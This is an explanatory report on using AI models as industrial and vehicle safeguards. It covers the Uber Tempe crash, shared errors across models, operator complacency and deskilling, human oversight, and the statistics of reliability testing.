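An AI system that supervises a safeguard can hide a fault in it. The earlier shutdown valve has one dangerous fault in 100 years, and its PFD is 0.005 under annual testing or 0.015 under three-year testing. Suppose the plant moves to three-year testing because a model now watches the valve, and technicians immediately repair every fault the model finds. If the model finds 90 per cent of faults, the PFD is 0.0015, which is lower than under annual testing. If it finds only 30 per cent, the PFD is 0.0105, about twice as high as under annual testing. The change reduces the PFD only if the model finds more than two-thirds of the faults.

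Operators may take years to learn which case their plant is in. Even with 100 such valves, they have only about one dangerous fault a year to check the model against, and they may not discover a fault the model missed until the next full test.

A supervising AI can also block a correct action. Faulty sensors cause unnecessary shutdowns, so an engineer might let a model judge whether an alarming reading is real before the shutdown system acts on it. But a runaway reaction and a broken sensor can both produce readings unlike anything in the training data, so the model may mistake one for the other. If the shutdown system has a PFD of 0.005 and the model wrongly overrules it on 2 per cent of real demands, the combined PFD is about 0.025, and the function drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1. A model that can only add shutdowns, and never cancel or delay one, cannot cause missed demands in this way, although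 it can cause more unnecessary shutdowns.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an automated test vehicle operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. It hit her at about 63 km/h.

The NTSB found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her previous positions each time the classification changed. It therefore failed to predict that she was crossing, and identified the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact.

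The system then held back its brakes for one second. Uber had programmed this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. By then, preventing the collision already required harder braking than the software allowed, and this was still true a second later. Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact, so it only sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. Although the delay was an ordinary design rule rather than a learned behaviour, it blocked a correct action in the way described above.

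The car also had Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and because the car's brake module had no way to decide which system should have priority if both sent braking commands.

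Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result, and the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. The car was travelling at about 70 km/h, roughly the highest speed at which Volvo's system was meant to avoid or reduce such collisions. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the conditions on a closed course with a standard XC90, which either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's systems without fully replacing their functions had removed a layer of safety and made the tests riskier.

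Uber had also removed a human safeguard. Until about five months before the crash, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. After installing a tablet that made recording easier, Uber gave both jobs to a single operator, and the change let it run more test cars. The remaining operator was looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash (see the next section).

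The technical conflict that led Uber to switch off Volvo's safeguards was real, but engineers could solve it. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command had priority, so both systems could run together. It had also removed the one-second delay and put a second person back in the car. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the delay, though by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h.

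### Do two different models give real diversity?

Volvo's braking system came from another company and had its own sensors. Running a second model on the same camera feed is cheaper, but it helps only if the two models make different mistakes.

Engineers faced the same question with conventional software. Knight and Leveson tested it in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two US universities each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before running on the same million random inputs.

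The programs were individually very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened about 127 times, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post by a software researcher. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

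Some of the shared mistakes came from difficult parts of the problem. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson concluded that duplicate programs may be less reliable than one would predict by assuming they fail independently, but not that they are useless. They cautioned that the result came from a single application and might not extend to others.

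Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They obtained 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages from five coding tools. On 429 inputs, two or more programs failed, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The main shared mistake was again geometric. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that encloses them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several of the tools.

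Combining programs still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, when Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three. However, much of this gain came from outvoting a few very poor programs. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group on 419, but the groups that failed at all averaged about 416 failures. Voting removes a mistake that only one program makes, but not one that two of the three share.

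These results also matter for safeguards that contain no AI model. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, predicts that commercial products will contain more and more code written by language models. An AI detector's software and the conventional shutdown controller behind it could then contain the same programming mistake, even if they came from different suppliers.

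Some of the largest measurements of shared errors in trained models come from language models, because hundreds of them have answered the same exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A buyer who picks the two most accurate models may therefore get two with similar weaknesses.

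These percentages are not beta factors for a safety function. Exam questions can contain tempting wrong options or flawed answer keys, which draw models to the same answer. If a detector can only choose between "stop" and "carry on", two models that are both wrong always give the same answer, so the relevant measure is how often both are wrong.

Confidence scores may not reveal shared errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT and Claude models were often highly confident in the wrong answers they shared. That comparison covered only 46 questions, and at least one of its tests for shared errors was not statistically significant.

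How a designer combines the models matters as much as how similar they are. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent. In an exam, nobody knows in advance which model to trust, but a safety designer can let any one of several models stop the machine. The system then misses a hazard only when every model misses it, but it also makes more false stops. If 15 models each cause one false stop a year at different times, the machine stops needlessly 15 times a year.

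An engineer has to test all the models together to predict how often they will all fail on the same case. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) shows that comparing them in pairs is not enough. For example, if three models each fail on 10 per cent of cases and every pair fails together on 2 per cent, all three might fail together on 2 per cent of cases or never.

For vision systems, whether two detectors fail together also depends on whether failures are counted per image or per object. If an image contains two people and each detector misses a different one, both have failed on that image, but together they have found everyone. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) therefore proposes measures that compare detectors object by object. A safety function needs the same comparison for the people and obstacles that are in danger.

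### When AI adds diversity

AI can also make the safeguards around a hazard more diverse, because it can use information that existing instruments do not collect. A railway's track circuits detect trains but not fallen trees, which a camera with a vision model might recognise. A thermal camera can show a gas leak that the wind is carrying away from every fixed detector.

Suppose a plant's fixed detectors miss 1 per cent of leaks when the wind blows towards them and 90 per cent when it blows away. If the wind blows away during one leak in ten, the detectors miss 9.9 per cent of leaks overall. The owner can add one of two AI systems. The first analyses the readings from the existing detectors. It misses 0.5 per cent of leaks when the wind blows towards the detectors and 80 per cent when it blows away, so on its own it would miss 8.5 per cent overall. The second uses a thermal camera and misses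 20 per cent of leaks whatever the wind direction.

The camera system is much less accurate on its own but far more useful here. If misses are otherwise unrelated, adding it reduces the share of leaks missed to 2 per cent, while adding the other system reduces it only to 7.2 per cent. A new safeguard's overall accuracy can therefore be misleading, and the relevant test is how many hazards it catches that the existing safeguards miss.

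If the camera system and the fixed detectors rely on the same shutdown valve, a stuck valve defeats both. The benefit of the camera also depends on keeping the fixed detectors in service. If the owner removes them because the camera has found leaks that they missed, the plant will miss 20 per cent of leaks, about twice as many as before it had the camera.

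## What do people do once an AI is watching?

When an AI system monitors for danger, the people who used to do so behave differently. Operators check less, start to ignore the system if it often raises false alarms, and lose the skill to act without it. Managers may then remove other safeguards or run the plant closer to its limits because the AI is there. Each of these changes can raise the accident rate even if the AI performs as well as it did in its tests.

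The core of this argument comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which examined process plants where a computer runs the process and an operator takes over when something goes wrong. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator also loses practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. After years of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Taking over also demands more skill than normal running, because something is usually already wrong.

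An operator who takes over must also know what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time.

Railways divide work in a similar way. *Understanding Is Key*, a study of trust among signallers, describes a system that can set the routes for all timetabled trains in normal operation. The signallers monitor it and have few other tasks until something unusual happens.

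### Operators check less

Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Plants use alarms for this reason, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. The operator of Uber's test car in Tempe also had the job of watching an automated system, and was looking down before the crash.

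A 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh measured how well people catch automation failures. Volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while automation watched the engine gauges. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, they caught about 33 per cent of the faults it missed. When its reliability kept changing, they caught about 82 per cent. In this experiment, the consistent reliability that engineers want in a safety component made people worse at catching its failures. The difference disappeared when the volunteers had only the gauges to watch.

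This matters for any calculation that counts the operator as a separate safeguard. Suppose an AI system misses 1 per cent of hazards, and an operator who checks independently would miss 10 per cent. Together they would miss one hazard in 1,000. But if the operator catches only a third of the hazards that the AI misses, as in the experiment, the two together miss about one in 150.

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, found a smaller effect. They gave 204 students a simulated air traffic control task. For half of them, the automation separated conflicting aircraft by itself. For the rest, it only highlighted aircraft converging at the same altitude, and the students decided whether to act. Both versions handled 24 of 30 conflicts and missed the same six. Students whose automation acted by itself took 12.1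 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed, but did not miss significantly more of them. The other group more often intervened when there was no conflict.

These students met a failure about every 15 minutes, which gave them good reason to stay alert. An operator in a real plant may go years without one, so the experiment may understate the problem.

People can also follow an AI's wrong advice, an error called automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks and no knowledge of them. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Experiments on non-experts may therefore exaggerate how often professionals accept bad advice.

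Training may also help, within limits. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice at a rate of 3.9 per cent, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. But the cadets were not similarly better at accepting good advice. The study's measure of automation bias also covers only people who follow wrong advice, not those who overlook a hazard because the AI gives no warning. Warning systems often fail this way, which leaves a sceptical operator with no advice to question.

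### Operators ignore frequent false alarms

A detector can be accurate on almost every check and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one check in 10,000 involves a hazard, and the detector catches 99 per cent of hazards but also raises the alarm on 1 per cent of safe checks. In 10,000 checks it raises, on average, about one real alarm and 100 false ones, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms are real.

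If the detector checks once a minute, 10,000 checks take about a week. The table shows what the operator would deal with in that week at different false-alarm rates, if the detector catches 99 per cent of hazards in every case.

| False alarms per safe check | False alarms a week | Real alarms a week | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.99 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.99 | 9% |
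| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.99 | 50% |

Even if the detector caught every hazard, the share of alarms that are real would hardly change. The false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold for even half of the alarms to be real.

At the highest rate, investigating each alarm for ten minutes takes an operator nearly 17 hours a week, almost all of it wasted. The operator could reasonably start skipping some. But if the operator responds to only half the alarms and cannot tell which are real, the detector and operator together catch 49.5 per cent of hazards, while a test of the detector alone would still give 99 per cent.

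*Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a paper on how people use imperfect automation, cites earlier research suggesting that an aid that is right less than about 70 to 75 per cent of the time can be worse than no aid. An aid can exceed that threshold and still give mostly false alarms. The detector in the example is right on 99 per cent of its checks, but 99 per cent of its alarms are wrong, and the operator mainly notices the alarms.

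Real alarms can cause a similar problem when many arrive at once, and one fault in a plant can trigger dozens. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, on a simulator of a formaldehyde plant. One group saw every alarm, and another had the less critical ones filtered out. In two scenarios with few alarms, the groups' error rates did not differ significantly. In a third, a cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor and set off a flood of alarms. The group with filtered alarms kept the temperature below the danger level more often. A test with few alarms may therefore miss a benefit that filtering would bring in an emergency.

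### People lose the skill to work without it

One of the few direct measurements of this effect comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres where the AI was switched on for some days and off for others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

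Before they started using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, the figure was 22.4 per cent (145 of 648) in examinations without AI. The fall was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. The later group contained more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so this difference doesn't explain the fall. The later group was also slightly younger, but the fall remained after adjustment for age and sex.

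Other changes may explain some of the result, because the study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme during the study, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that this heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, which could partly be chance. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

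A Norwegian trial produced a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They recorded the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a rougher measure than confirmed adenomas. Among experienced doctors the rate was 28.3 per cent before AI and 27.2 per cent after its removal. Among less experienced doctors it was 31.9 per cent before and 36.3 per cent after. Neither change was significant after adjustment, but some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

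Both results can be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once people work without AI again. The Polish situation is closer to that of a plant or railway, because operators there will have been relying on the AI system until the moment it fails and won't have months to recover.

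Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them regular practice on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so the training must teach general ways of diagnosing problems as well as responses to known ones. The better the automation works, the fewer chances operators have to learn on the job, and the more the plant may need to spend on their training. CISA and ASD's ACSC similarly advise training staff who work with industrial AI to check its outputs against other evidence, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses.

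### Managers remove other safeguards or run closer to the limit

Managers respond to an AI system too, and their decisions can affect every shift. They may cut inspection rounds because a camera now monitors for leaks, or reduce the crew, as Uber did in its test cars. A lack of accidents since the AI was installed can make each cut look justified, but it is weak evidence that the AI could have prevented accidents alone, because the old safeguards were also in place.

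Running a plant closer to its limits can increase risk even if no safeguard is removed. Suppose the pressure in a vessel reaches the shutdown point 0.2 times a year, and the automatic shutdown fails one time in 100. The vessel then bursts once in 500 years on average. An AI system that warns operators early prevents half of these pressure rises, so the vessel bursts once in 1,000 years. Managers then raise the normal operating pressure to increase output, and dangerous pressure rises begin four times as often. The AI still prevents half of them, but the vessel now bursts once in 250 years. That is twice as often as before the AI was installed, although the AI and the shutdown system both work as well as ever.

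A railway could do the same by letting trains with an obstacle detector run at full speed in fog. Drivers used to slow down in fog because they could not see far ahead. If they no longer slow down, the detector will have to catch more obstacles in the conditions where it is most likely to miss them.

To detect either of these changes, the operator would have to record how often the hazard arises, what speeds and pressures the plant runs at, and which other checks staff still carry out. Measuring the AI's accuracy would not reveal them.

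### When is a human in the loop a safeguard?

Suppliers and operators often answer concerns about an AI system by saying that a person can always step in. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a multidisciplinary framework for human oversight, lists what that person needs. The relevant information must be available, and the person must notice it and interpret it correctly. The person must also have the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and an intervention that can still work. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet understand the conditions for effective oversight of AI, so the list provides requirements to check but is not a tested method for achieving it.

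Time is the easiest of these to check. Bainbridge argued that a person can shut down a process manually if it can safely be left for several minutes while they work out what is happening. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic, and if engineers cannot make that response reliable enough, they should not build a process whose failure would be unacceptable. The 12.1-second delay in the air traffic experiment may be tolerable when aircraft are minutes apart, but a train at 72 km/h covers 242 metres in that time, more than the 200 metres it needed to stop in the earlier example.

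The time available also depends on whether the failure comes with a warning. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, a study of drivers who have to take over when automation fails without warning, classifies failures by how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing. This measure is useful for other systems too. The person has to notice the failure, understand it and act within that time, so reaction time to a loud alarm is the wrong figure to compare it with.

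To catch an AI's mistakes, people need information that doesn't come from the AI. If a gas-detection model misses a leak and the operator's screen shows only the model's verdict, the operator sees "normal" and has no reason to act. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Even the right controls may not help people who don't know what the automation is doing, as was the case for the Lion Air crew with MCAS.

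People with formal authority to override an AI may still be reluctant to do so. In the Science Media Centre Spain article, Allan Tucker of Brunel University of London pointed out that an expert who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong will have to defend the decision, so agreeing can seem less risky. Productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of an AI's outputs add to the pressure to agree. Gaube and colleagues warn that an organisation creates an illusion of human control when it gives people responsibility but no real power to prevent harm.

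Some of the clearest experimental evidence is for the effect of workload. In Griffiths and colleagues' experiment, each one-point rise in a student's workload above their own average, on a ten-point scale, reduced the odds of resolving a conflict the automation had missed by a factor of 1.75. For fatigue the factor was 1.40. Higher trust in the automation was associated with better detection of its failures, contrary to a simple account of overreliance. An earlier experiment by the same group linked rising trust to slower responses, so the effect of trust remains uncertain.

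Together, these experiments suggest that oversight helps most when people are experts in the task, do part of the work themselves and are not overloaded. The best arrangement may therefore be less automated than the technology allows. If the AI highlights possible dangers and the operator decides what to do, the operator has more routine work but may respond faster when the AI misses something.

### Evidence that AI and automation help overall

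Automated help can still improve people's performance. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) found that an AI support system for a simulated process plant could improve operators' performance and reduce their workload, but that operators might understand the situation less well as they came to depend on its guidance. In the Norwegian trial, less experienced doctors found polyps in 39.5 per cent of examinations with AI, compared with 31.9 per cent before it, while experienced doctors showed no measurable improvement.

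The measured benefit of AI depends on what it is compared with. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. In their own centres, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of examinations before they had AI. Once they had it, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations with AI and 22.4 per cent of those without it during the same months. If using AI weakens people's unaided performance, a trial that alternates between aided and unaided examinations can overstate the benefit, so a fair test needs a baseline from before anyone started using the system.

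For road vehicles, crash records provide a more direct test. In an analysis published in 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without collision-avoidance systems. Cars with only a collision warning, which relies on the driver to brake, ran into the vehicle ahead 27 per cent less often than cars without either system, and cars with both a warning and automatic braking did so 50 per cent less often. These figures come from actual crashes, so they already include the effect of any drivers who paid less attention because they had the system.

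The result is consistent with Bainbridge's argument. Drivers with automatic emergency braking still steer, brake and watch the road, so they stay in practice. The system acts only in the last moments, when a person would often be too late, and does not rely on the driver noticing an alarm. An operator who watches an automated plant for months and then has to take over when it fails has the opposite job, so the success of automatic braking is poor evidence that this operator will manage.

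## How much testing would show that an AI safety component is reliable enough?

Researchers could measure the benefit of automatic braking from crash records because many cars already had it. A new AI safety component has no such record, so its developer has to show by testing that it will fail on few enough of the occasions when it is needed. The number of tests needed depends on the probability of failure on demand (PFD) that the developer wants to claim.

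Suppose the claim is that the PFD is below p. A component whose PFD is exactly p handles one demand correctly with probability 1 − p, and n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer needs enough demands to bring that probability down to 5 per cent, so that a component no better than p would rarely get through:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For small values of p, this is close to 3 ÷ p. The last column of the table shows how many demands the developer needs if the component misses one of them.

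| Claimed PFD | SIL target it would meet | Demands with no miss | Demands with one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | SIL 1 | 29 | 46 |
| Below 0.01 | SIL 2 | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.001 | SIL 3 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| Below 0.0001 | SIL 4 | 29,956 | 47,437 |

Engineers call this 95 per cent confidence. It means that a component that falls short of the claim has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing, not that the claim has a 95 per cent chance of being true. Good components also often fail the test. A component with a PFD of 0.005, half the claimed 0.01, has only a 22 per cent chance of handling 299 demands without a miss. Even one with a PFD of 0.001 fails the test about one time in four.

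Developers can feasibly run enough tests for SIL 1 and SIL 2 if the hazard can be staged safely. Functions that act continuously can have far stricter targets. To show fewer than one dangerous failure in a billion hours, a developer needs about 3 billion failure-free hours. One unit running day and night would take about 342,000 years to accumulate them, and 10,000 units would take about 34 years.

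### Two warnings from 1993

Civil aviation sets a limit of one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) report in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, so the target is not absurdly strict.

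If an assessor knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, the program has an even chance of running for another 1,000 hours before its first failure. For an even chance of a billion more hours, the assessor must first observe a billion failure-free hours. Repairing faults during testing helps less and less, because testers first find the faults that cause failures most often. In the records of one command and control system, a nearly twelvefold increase in testing lengthened the average time between failures less than fourfold.

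Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also found an exception that matters for safety functions, which is that a system that rarely receives inputs could need far less testing. Suppose the permitted chance of failure is one in a billion over ten hours, and each test takes a tenth of a second. A system that receives ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing, but one that receives one input a month would need 16 days. They cautioned that each test of such a slow system usually takes longer, and that somebody also has to decide whether each answer was right.

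Faster computers have since made such testing more practical. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that engineers can now run very large numbers of tests on emulators. The doubt is then about the test equipment and the "oracle", the rule or person that decides whether an answer is correct. Others had assumed that Littlewood and Strigini set a fixed limit, such as a PFD of 0.0001, but they deny this because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) similarly argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

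The basic difficulty remains, and some targets have become stricter. Littlewood and Strigini report that the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant needed a probability of failure on demand of one in ten million, while that of the EPR, a later reactor design proposed for Britain, needed one in a billion.

### How AI breaks the formula's assumptions

The formula holds if the tests are independent and reflect real service conditions, and if the component does not change afterwards. All three assumptions are harder to satisfy for a learned model than for a relay.

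A camera that records 30 images a second collects 3,000 images in 100 seconds. Suppose these show 100 encounters with people, each lasting one second, and the model either detects the person throughout an encounter or misses them throughout. The developer then has 100 independent tests, which support a PFD of about 0.03. Counting each image as a separate test would wrongly give 0.001. Test images that closely resemble the training images are even weaker evidence, because the model may have memorised them.

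If tests might be correlated, a very long run without failures can lower the confidence that an assessor can safely claim, because it may mean that the tests are too easy or that the oracle is missing failures. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, considered an assessor who starts out 75 per cent confident that some software has a probability of failure on demand of 0.00001 or better, and wants to show that it is below 0.0001. If the assessor allows any chance that successes tend to follow successes, failure-free tests first raise the confidence that the assessor can safely claim and eventually lower it. This reversal does not occur if the software has a real chance of being free of faults, as a simple reactor protection system might. Salako and Zhao do not expect the machine learning in autonomous vehicles to have such a chance.

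Rare hazards can also be missing from the tests. Suppose 1 per cent of real demands involve a person lying on the ground, and the model misses all of them. A random sample of 299 demands has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such person and exposing the fault. If the developer never thought of filming people lying down, the chance is zero, however many images the test set contains. A list of the conditions the system should handle is not enough either, because it leaves out how often each occurs, and the fog example showed how much that matters.

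Engineers can often interpolate between test results. For example, a beam that holds 10 tonnes and 12 tonnes will also hold 11. In its report, Adelard warns that an AI model's output may change abruptly between similar inputs, so success on two images does not guarantee success on one that lies between them. Adelard considers it very unlikely that testing alone could give enough confidence in an AI component.

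Retraining undermines the third assumption. According to Adelard's report, a change to the data or the model requires the developer to repeat all testing, even if the change was meant to correct one weakness. But if the developer can repeat the test after each failure, a model that has not improved may eventually pass by chance. Suppose the developer retrains the model after every miss and tests each new version on 299 new demands, but the PFD stays at 0.01. The developer then has about an even chance of passing within 14 attempts.

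A stricter rule still counts a failure after it has been repaired. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes a 1997 calculation by Littlewood and Wright that assumes the repair made no difference. Software that would have passed after 4,602 demands without a failure needs 9,229 demands in total if it fails once, and 13,855 if it fails twice. Even this may be too lenient for a retrained model, because the new version could be worse than the old one.

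### Can simulation supply the missing tests?

Simulated demands are easy to generate, and they can include events that nobody would arrange in reality, such as a child running in front of a train. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), the robotaxi company Waymo had by then simulated more than 10 billion miles of driving, about 500 times as many as its vehicles had driven on roads.

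If a model handled a million simulated demands without a miss, the formula would support a PFD of 0.000003 in the simulator. But suppose real lenses produce glare that the simulator does not reproduce, and this glare makes the model miss one real obstacle in 500. The PFD in service is then at least 0.002, and another million simulated demands would not reveal the problem.

A developer can check the simulator by staging the same events in simulation and in reality. If the results match in all 299 pairs of tests, the developer has 95 per cent confidence that the simulator and reality disagree on fewer than 1 per cent of demands. However, if the component passed every test, the 299 real tests alone would support a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01. To claim a lower PFD, the developer needs another reason to trust the simulator. Well-understood physics may provide that reason for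 a component that reads pressures and temperatures, but simulated images of rain, fog and dirty lenses are much harder to justify. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, found no rigorous method for measuring a simulator's fidelity and translating it into risk.

Zhao and colleagues raise a second problem, the choice of tests. Developers of autonomous vehicles often pick difficult scenarios because these should expose more faults. The resulting failure rate is not a probability of failure on demand (PFD) unless someone weights each scenario by how often it occurs in service. Finding many faults also may not make a vehicle much safer, because removing several that would each cause a failure once in 5,000 years improves safety less than removing one that would cause a failure every five years.

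In "shadow mode" testing, the model runs in the real plant or vehicle instead of a simulator, but its output controls nothing. Engineers later compare its decisions with what happened. The number of real demands limits how much evidence this can produce. A site with one demand a year would take 299 years to support a PFD of 0.01, but a fleet of 500 trains with one demand each a year could do it in about seven months.

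Once the component can apply a brake, its reliability is harder to judge, because a safe stop does not show whether the stop was necessary. Salako and Muhammad (2026) point out in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that analysts then have to reconstruct what would have happened if the component had not intervened, using a model that may be wrong.

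### Separate estimates for each situation

A developer with a limited number of tests can direct them to where they matter most. In the CUBICS method, Herd and colleagues divide the operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night, make a separate estimate for each, and weight the estimates by how often each situation occurs. For their people detector, this gave the same overall detection rate as pooling all the images, but about 21 times as much uncertainty on the method's own scale, because there was little evidence for some situations, which pooling had hidden.

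Splitting the estimate by operating condition can reduce the number of tests needed. If fog accounts for 1 per cent of demands, a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1 in fog adds only 0.001 to the overall PFD. A developer who wants to claim an overall PFD of 0.01 might therefore need only a few dozen tests in fog, and could run the rest in more common conditions.

But each yes-or-no distinction, such as day or night and wet or dry, doubles the number of situations. Ten distinctions produce 1,024 situations, and testing each with 299 demands would take 306,176 demands. Many situations also have almost no data. Herd and colleagues had one example of a truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. Their method estimated a detection rate of 33 per cent, which was above zero only because the method started from an assumed rate of 50 per cent. The method also showed that the estimate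 was highly uncertain, which is more useful than reporting zero out of one.

The method also depends on labelling each situation correctly. When Herd and colleagues deliberately mixed results from clear days into the data for foggy dawns, the estimate for fog became too optimistic. The method cannot produce an estimate for a situation that nobody has put on the list.

### Bayesian methods and prior evidence

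Assessors usually know something about a component before testing it. Bayesian methods let them state their initial confidence as a probability, called a prior, and update it as results arrive.

Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident that a component meets its design goal, a PFD of 0.0001 or better, and needs 95 per cent confidence that the PFD is no worse than 0.001. A cautious assessor makes the least favourable assumptions that fit these beliefs: the PFD is exactly 0.0001 if the component meets its goal, and only just above 0.001 if it does not. After n demands without a miss:

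confidence = 0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ ÷ (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

This approach reaches 95 per cent confidence after 830 demands, compared with 2,995 under the original formula. The result depends heavily on the initial confidence. The approach is a simple case of conservative Bayesian inference, which both papers by Salako and Muhammad develop further.

| Initial confidence that the component meets its goal | Demands needed with no miss |
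|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 75% | 2,050 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 94% | 215 |

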